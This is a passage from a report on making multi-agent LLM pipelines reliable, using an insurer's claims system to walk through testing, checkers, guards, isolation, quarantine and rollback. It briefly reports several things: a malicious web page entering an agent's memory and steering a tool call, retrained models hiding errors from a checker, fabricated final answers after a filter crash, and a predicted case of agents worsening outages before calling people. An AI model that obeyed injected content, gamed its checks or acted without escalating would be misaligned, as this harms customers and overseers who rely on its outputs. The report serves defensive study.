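At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues found in their 2025 study of hosted models, a pipeline of three models would change every 141 days. If the insurer handled 100 claims a day, it would need 300 days to collect 30,000 live claims. The chance that no model changed in that time is about 12%, assuming changes are independent and occur at a steady rate. Replaying old claims makes the test faster, but on average the result would still be out of date within five months.

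Even for OpenAI's models, which showed no changes over a combined 6.9 years of tracking, the true rate could be as high as 0.43 changes per model per year by the rule of three.

That study needed the probabilities behind a model's answer, which many providers do not release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text. It searches for inputs on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so repeated requests at temperature zero sometimes return one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens still appears.

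The researchers used this method to check 53 hosted models once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per model per year, though the period was short and they had picked mostly cheap models. One change matched an entry in the public records of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

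Neither method measures how much a change matters to the customer. In laboratory tests, both could usually detect a single step of extra training, which might make no difference to the insurer's extractor. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a more harmful case, in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Users' first reports were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback.

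The text-only method is a cheap way for the insurer to find out when to test again. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per model per year at the average price of the models tested. But the search for suitable inputs failed on roughly a fifth of hosted models, and the method would not detect a change in the retriever's archive.

### The case for minimising trust in learned parts

Passenger aircraft meet their reliability targets, although nobody has tested them for a billion hours. In a report revised in 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the confidence testing doesn't provide comes from understanding the design. Engineers examine what the software must do and how it does it until they have good reason to believe it contains no faults, and then they test it.

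Prior confidence of this kind greatly increases what a test can support. If engineers are 95% sure that a system has no faults, and it runs for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 10*n* hours without failing is at least 96%, even at the least favourable failure rate. A system without faults will never fail, and one that fails often would probably have failed during the test, so the danger comes mainly from faults that rarely cause failures. Without any prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance at 9%. Manufacturers can proceed in stages. For example, 10,000 hours of testing can support the first 100,000 hours of service, and that service adds evidence for the next stage.

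Bloomfield and Rushby argue that learned components do not allow this, because engineers develop them by experiment and cannot understand their inner workings in enough detail. They therefore want a system's safety case to depend as little as possible on its learned parts. Simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered, should guard against the learned parts' mistakes. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which engineers try to justify confidence in the learned parts themselves through training, testing and built-in safeguards.

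They treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to recognise them, which usually requires a learned component. Some trust in learned parts is then unavoidable, and the question is how much evidence can support it.

### Could interpretability supply the missing confidence?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained model produces its outputs. If it succeeded, it could give engineers the prior confidence they get from reading a conventional design. Even partial success would be valuable, because in the same calculation, being 50% sure that a component has no faults raises the chance of another 10*n* clean hours from 9% to at least 59%.

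But nobody can be even 50% sure that an extractor has no faults when it misreads some policies. Interpretability could more plausibly support a narrow claim, such as that the extractor never copies a limit from another customer's policy, but current methods of reading a model's internal activity seem too unreliable even for that. For instance, Gorbett and colleagues' detector of false claims did only somewhat better than guessing on new datasets, and it would not work on the insurer's rented models.

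### What monitoring and measurement can support

Monitoring has an advantage over advance testing because live claims come from the true operational profile. Pan and colleagues argue that a case for an AI system's reliability should combine testing before release with monitoring and failure analysis afterwards. They recommend statistical methods for detecting changes as results arrive. They also treat retraining or a stricter rule as a repair, and engineers must measure its effect. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also value monitoring, cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet of aircraft considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.

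Monitoring can be slow, however, because a wrong payment looks like a right one until somebody checks it. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong payments from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer would have to check about 1,400 payments made after the update. If it checks ten a day, that takes 140 days. A pipeline of three hosted models changes about that often on average, so the next change could arrive before the insurer has noticed the last one.

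Rabanser and colleagues try to get more information out of each test. They use twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to altered conditions, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. Better scores on some of these measures help even if the failure rate stays the same. For example, if an insurer's extractor has low confidence mainly when it is wrong, the insurer can send those cases to staff. Across 24 months of model releases, the combined score for the first three groups improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

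The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the combined score so that good average behaviour cannot hide rare disasters, but the safety score itself can still hide them. They advise people to look at the individual measures too, and say that measurement should complement human oversight and monitoring, not replace them.

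They also argue that the required reliability should depend on how independently an agent acts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. This narrows the disagreement with Bloomfield and Rushby, whose objection to relying on tests is strongest where failures must be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a failure rate of about one in 1,000 needs only "weak" assurance, compared with one in a billion for fatal accidents.

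The insurer could support an error rate of one in 1,000 with 3,000 claims processed without an error, if its system were good enough to pass. Checking them would take 500 hours, and repeating the full test after every model change would take about 1,300 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would take 13,000 hours a year, and the insurer would probably do better to spend that money on limiting the harm from wrong outputs.

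## Which designs keep failures from spreading?

If no affordable amount of testing can rule out wrong payments, the insurer has to limit the harm they do. It can check messages between agents, restrict what each agent may do, and prepare ways to stop or undo a change. Restrictions work well once somebody knows what to block, but it is much harder to recognise a wrong result that looks right. Every safeguard also adds a component that can fail, and some have caused outages.

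### Typed and validated interfaces

A typed interface defines what a message must contain and in what format. The insurer might require the extractor to return a policy number, a limit in euros and a date, each in a fixed format, and have a program reject anything else. This stops garbled replies and removes the ambiguity of a date like "04/03". But it still lets through any wrong value in the right format, including the outdated €5,000 limit.

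*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of connecting the model GPT-4o-mini to business software. When the model extracted data from invoices and complaints, 1,194 of 1,800 outputs had the right format. An automatic scorer flagged the content of 642 of these (54%). One wrong field was enough for a flag, and the best set-ups still got about 92% of fields right. In a small follow-up test, retries raised the weakest set-up's calls per task from one to 2.2 but did not change its score.

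Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, similarly found that formal specifications reduced agents' malformed tool calls but not well-formed calls that made no sense for the task. The one small model they tested completed no tasks, so their study cannot show whether better-formed calls improve task results.

Engineers can add rules that check content. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed checks at handoffs, such as halting when a business deal's total differs from the sum of its items. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tests individual claims while a model is still reasoning, and each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds. Its checker found a violation in 22 to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model, but it can also reject claims that are valid only under a problem's particular assumptions.

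### Circuit breakers and separate resources

A circuit breaker counts a component's failures and stops sending it work when there are too many. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, set theirs to trip after five failures in 30 seconds. For the next 30 seconds, the other components get a standard fallback reply at once instead of waiting. In eight of the ten timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy studied, waiting on one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80% within minutes.

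An ordinary circuit breaker counts error messages, but an extractor that returns wrong limits still reports success every time. The breaker therefore also needs a measure of output quality, and it can't detect bad output more reliably than that measure does.

Engineers can also give each component its own memory, connections and request quota, so that an overloaded agent cannot use up resources the others need. These limits don't stop a wrong message from spreading, because the next agent is supposed to read it.

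### The study of 150 incidents

Both designs are among the five in Paul and Nandy's catalogue, which is based on 150 incidents in working AI systems. They took 97 from the public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. They sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories: retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), orchestration (28) and integration, meaning mismatched data formats (24).

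In about half of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while its output was wrong. Such failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job re-indexed the documents with a new model while the old model still encoded the queries. The search returned irrelevant documents for nine days before a user's complaint led to an investigation.

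Paul and Nandy then built a test system of six components and injected one fault for each failure mode, running 100 trials with and without each design.

| Design | What it does | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Cut off a failing component | Failures reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Under 2 ms, and 30 seconds of fallback replies after tripping |
| Output quality gates | Hold back low-scoring output between components | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 ms per request |
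| Component isolation | Separates memory and quotas | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validators | Check that values are plausible and answers fit the question | Caught 81% of errors in correctly formatted output | 80–150 ms |
| Typed interfaces | Enforce message formats | 92% fewer integration failures | 5–15 ms per handoff |

Systems with three or more of these designs recovered from a failure in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems without them, a reduction of 71%.

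The incidents are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a documented cause and that users had noticed or an alarm had reported to the engineer on duty. This excludes unnoticed and unexplained failures, so silent failures are probably undercounted. The company reports come from a few organisations, and the open-source ones are skewed towards two popular frameworks.

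The 71% figure is weaker evidence. The comparison system had only unstructured monitoring and lacked automatic retries, which Paul and Nandy acknowledge production teams often use, so the result cannot show how much the designs add to ordinary practice. A recovery time of half an hour is also hard to reconcile with silent failures that go undetected for days, and the paper does not explain when the measurement of recovery time began or how the test system restored service.

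The paper and its presentation also disagree about what the 40% figure measures. The paper states that no single design addresses more than 40% of failure modes, but the slides that Paul and Nandy presented give 40% as the largest reduction in recovery time from any single design. The slides also mention "matched incident cohorts", which the paper does not describe.

The five effects use five different measures, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. Typed interfaces have the highest percentage, 92%, but it applies only to integration failures, which made up 16% of the incidents. Even if that figure held in practice, typed interfaces would prevent only about 15% of all incidents. Paul and Nandy give no false-alarm rates for the gates and validators, so the insurer cannot tell how useful a 73% catch rate is.

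### The value of a checker

Suppose the insurer's extractor reads 1,000 policies and gets 100 of them wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong results and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. It holds back 80 wrong results and 45 correct ones, and releases 20 wrong results and 855 correct ones. The error rate among released results is

20 / (20 + 855) = 2.3%,

down from 10%. Staff have to work through the 125 rejected results, which takes about 21 hours at ten minutes each, and 45 of those results needed no correction. With a better extractor that gets only 10 policies wrong, the checker would reject about 58 results, of which 50 would be correct.

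The checker may do worse on this extractor's errors than it did in testing. If half of the errors come from a cause it cannot detect, such as handwriting that both models misread the same way, it catches 80% of only the other half, or 40% of the total.

| Per 1,000 policies | Checker performs as tested | Checker is blind to half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 80 | 40 |
| Correct results rejected | 45 | 45 |
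| Results sent to staff | 125 | 85 |
| Wrong results released | 20 | 60 |
| Error rate among released results | 2.3% | 6.6% |

A manager would see only that rejections had fallen from 125 to 85, which looks like a better extractor.

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it cuts the error rate among released results from 2.3% to 0.5%. If it misses the same 20 errors but still rejects another 5% of the correct results, the error rate rises to 2.4%.

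### Blind spots in practice

Checkers have more trouble with some workers than with others. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check school mathematics by models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. One explanation, from *Variation in Verification* (2025), is that stronger models make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that engineers should measure a checker's blind spots on the worker's own errors rather than on artificial ones.

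A stronger checker misses fewer errors but costs more. On harder mathematics, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a small model's wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers even though only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that this over-rejection cancels the saving from using a cheap worker. By their own figures, though, about 37 of every 46 rejections were justified, so most of the cost came from the worker's mistakes.

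They also retrained a small model on the answers its checker had rejected. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate among delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. The result comes from a single training run with older models, but the gap is too large to be noise. The insurer should therefore have staff check a random sample of released payments as well as the rejected ones.

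Using a model from another company as a checker may help catch errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the code and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models.

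Better instructions can also raise the catch rate. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a prompt that listed types of error raised detection of missing reasoning steps from 31% to 79%, with 20% false alarms in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90%, but with 50% false alarms. A checker with those rates would send the insurer's staff 540 results instead of 125, and 2.2% of the results it released would still be wrong, barely better than the original 2.3%.

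### Checking against an outside source

To catch the outdated limit, a checker needs a separate source, such as a register of the policies now in force.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined which controls could have addressed the original error in 95 failed runs. An independent judge could have done so in 74% of them, a precise task contract in 67%, and re-checking the agent's beliefs against its environment in 43%. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents seldom acted on it. These figures are a language model's judgements from reading the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

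A trusted value can do more to stop errors from spreading than the model that uses it. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a language model that routed work through seven stages cut the spread of hidden errors to less than a fifth of the usual level. But the researchers had given the model the correct value from an earlier stage, and they attribute most of the benefit to that value. If every check relies on the same source for such values, that source is also a single point of failure.

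### Guards and separate permissions

A guard is a small conventional program that can overrule a learned component. The insurer's guard might refuse any payment above a fixed sum or to an unknown account, whatever reasons the decider gives. Because a guard is simple, engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove that it follows its rules. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but limiting its authority like an untrusted account's. A guard does not catch permitted actions based on wrong information, such as paying the right customer €1,000 too little.

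Separate permissions and memories limit the damage further. The retriever needs permission to read the archive but not to make payments, and clearing the agents' memory after each claim keeps a wrong limit from carrying over to the next. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that serious failures often cross several boundaries. For example, a malicious web page may enter an agent's memory and later influence a tool call, so securing one interface is not enough.

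Isolation also discards useful information. An agent that discovers an outdated policy cannot warn the agents on the next claim if its memory has been erased. Passing on only a short summary can also lose information. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests what happens to a binding restriction at such handoffs, where shortening a message can drop a field or turn an order to stop into a caveat.

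### Stopping an error that has already spread

By the time somebody notices a faulty output, other agents may have read it. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, built a system that records what each agent reads. After an alert, a coordinator traces the faulty output to every agent that used it, directly or through others. It can then quarantine all of them, or look for the cheapest set of blocks that separates them from the actions the operator wants to protect. The cost of a block is the healthy work it interrupts. A block counts only if it will arrive in time:

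current time + planning time + delivery delay < earliest time of the harmful action.

In one test, a home assistant read a corrupted schedule, and the alert came 15 seconds after it started work. The table shows what happened afterwards, averaged across runs.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the bad schedule | Commands from an unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
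| Block the faulty output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cheapest set of blocks | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Blocking the faulty output came too late because the assistant had already read it. The minimal set of blocks protected the lamps, but the assistant still gave answers based on the bad schedule. An insurer that protected only its payments in this way might keep telling customers the wrong limit.

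Stopping the faulty agent's team worked as well as quarantine here, but on more complex workflows it fully contained the fault in only 15 of 54 runs. Quarantine, the least disruptive set of blocks, and stopping everything downstream all fully contained it in all 54. Quarantine kept a median of 83% of the healthy work and the blocks kept 100%, while stopping everything downstream kept only 38%.

Zhan and colleagues identified the faulty output for the system in these tests, so the results measure how well it contains errors, not how well it finds them. In a separate test, its own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but those faults involved agents exceeding their permissions or time limits, which an outdated policy would not cause. The coordinator is also a bottleneck. When the researchers spread the work over 63 simulated sites, its records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs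 avoided harmful actions after the alert.

Catching an error before other agents read it avoids having to correct it as it spreads. Xie and colleagues proposed a filter that checks claims before agents pass them on, and it raised the rate of successful defence from 32% to 89%.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a change reaches a small share of users first, and software reverts it if problems appear. Cloudflare adopted staged rollouts for most of its configuration changes after its November 2025 outage, which ended when engineers restored an earlier version of a faulty file. If its proxies cannot read a new file, they now keep the last good one, or let traffic through without bot scores if they have none. The company expects the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

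These safeguards cause delay, and Cloudflare had been sending the file out quickly to keep up with new threats. Falling back on the last good version can also be harmful when the problem is old information. An archive that did so could keep supplying the outdated policy.

Staged rollout catches faults that appear quickly, such as crashes. An update that slightly increases the number of wrong payments could pass every stage before anyone noticed. Rollback then restores the software but does not recover the money. When Zhan and colleagues rolled workflows back with LangGraph, the replays repeated 25 external actions, which for the insurer could mean paying claims twice. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent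 would have repeated it.

### Safeguards that caused failures

The 200-feature limit that crashed the proxies in November was a safeguard against excessive memory use. On 5 December, a kill switch, which lets engineers turn off a feature immediately, caused another outage. The outage affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). The switch correctly skipped a rule, but later code expected a result from that rule and failed. Cloudflare explains that the bug had gone undetected for years because nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, since every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and engineers then need ways to change it while it runs.

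A system can also give a wrong answer instead of stopping when a safety filter blocks an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that a model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of 58 benchmark runs. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The insurer should test its pipeline to make sure it holds the payment when a safeguard stops an agent.

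### Escalation to a person

Pan and colleagues consider it reliable behaviour for a system to recognise that its reasoning is incomplete and ask a person. Asking helps only if the person can find out more than the agent could. A claims handler who sees only the extractor's figure and the old document will probably approve the €5,000 too.

The timing of human involvement also matters. Some engineers want AI agents to respond to outages first and call people only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026) predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will one day make a difficult outage worse before anyone is called. People would then have to untangle the original problem from the agents' attempted repairs, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

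People also need access that does not depend on the failed system. Cloudflare's engineers used the company's own security products to reach their tools, so a network-wide outage could lock them out. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff rehearsed using it in April 2026. The insurer would similarly need a way to halt payments even when its agents and their providers have failed.
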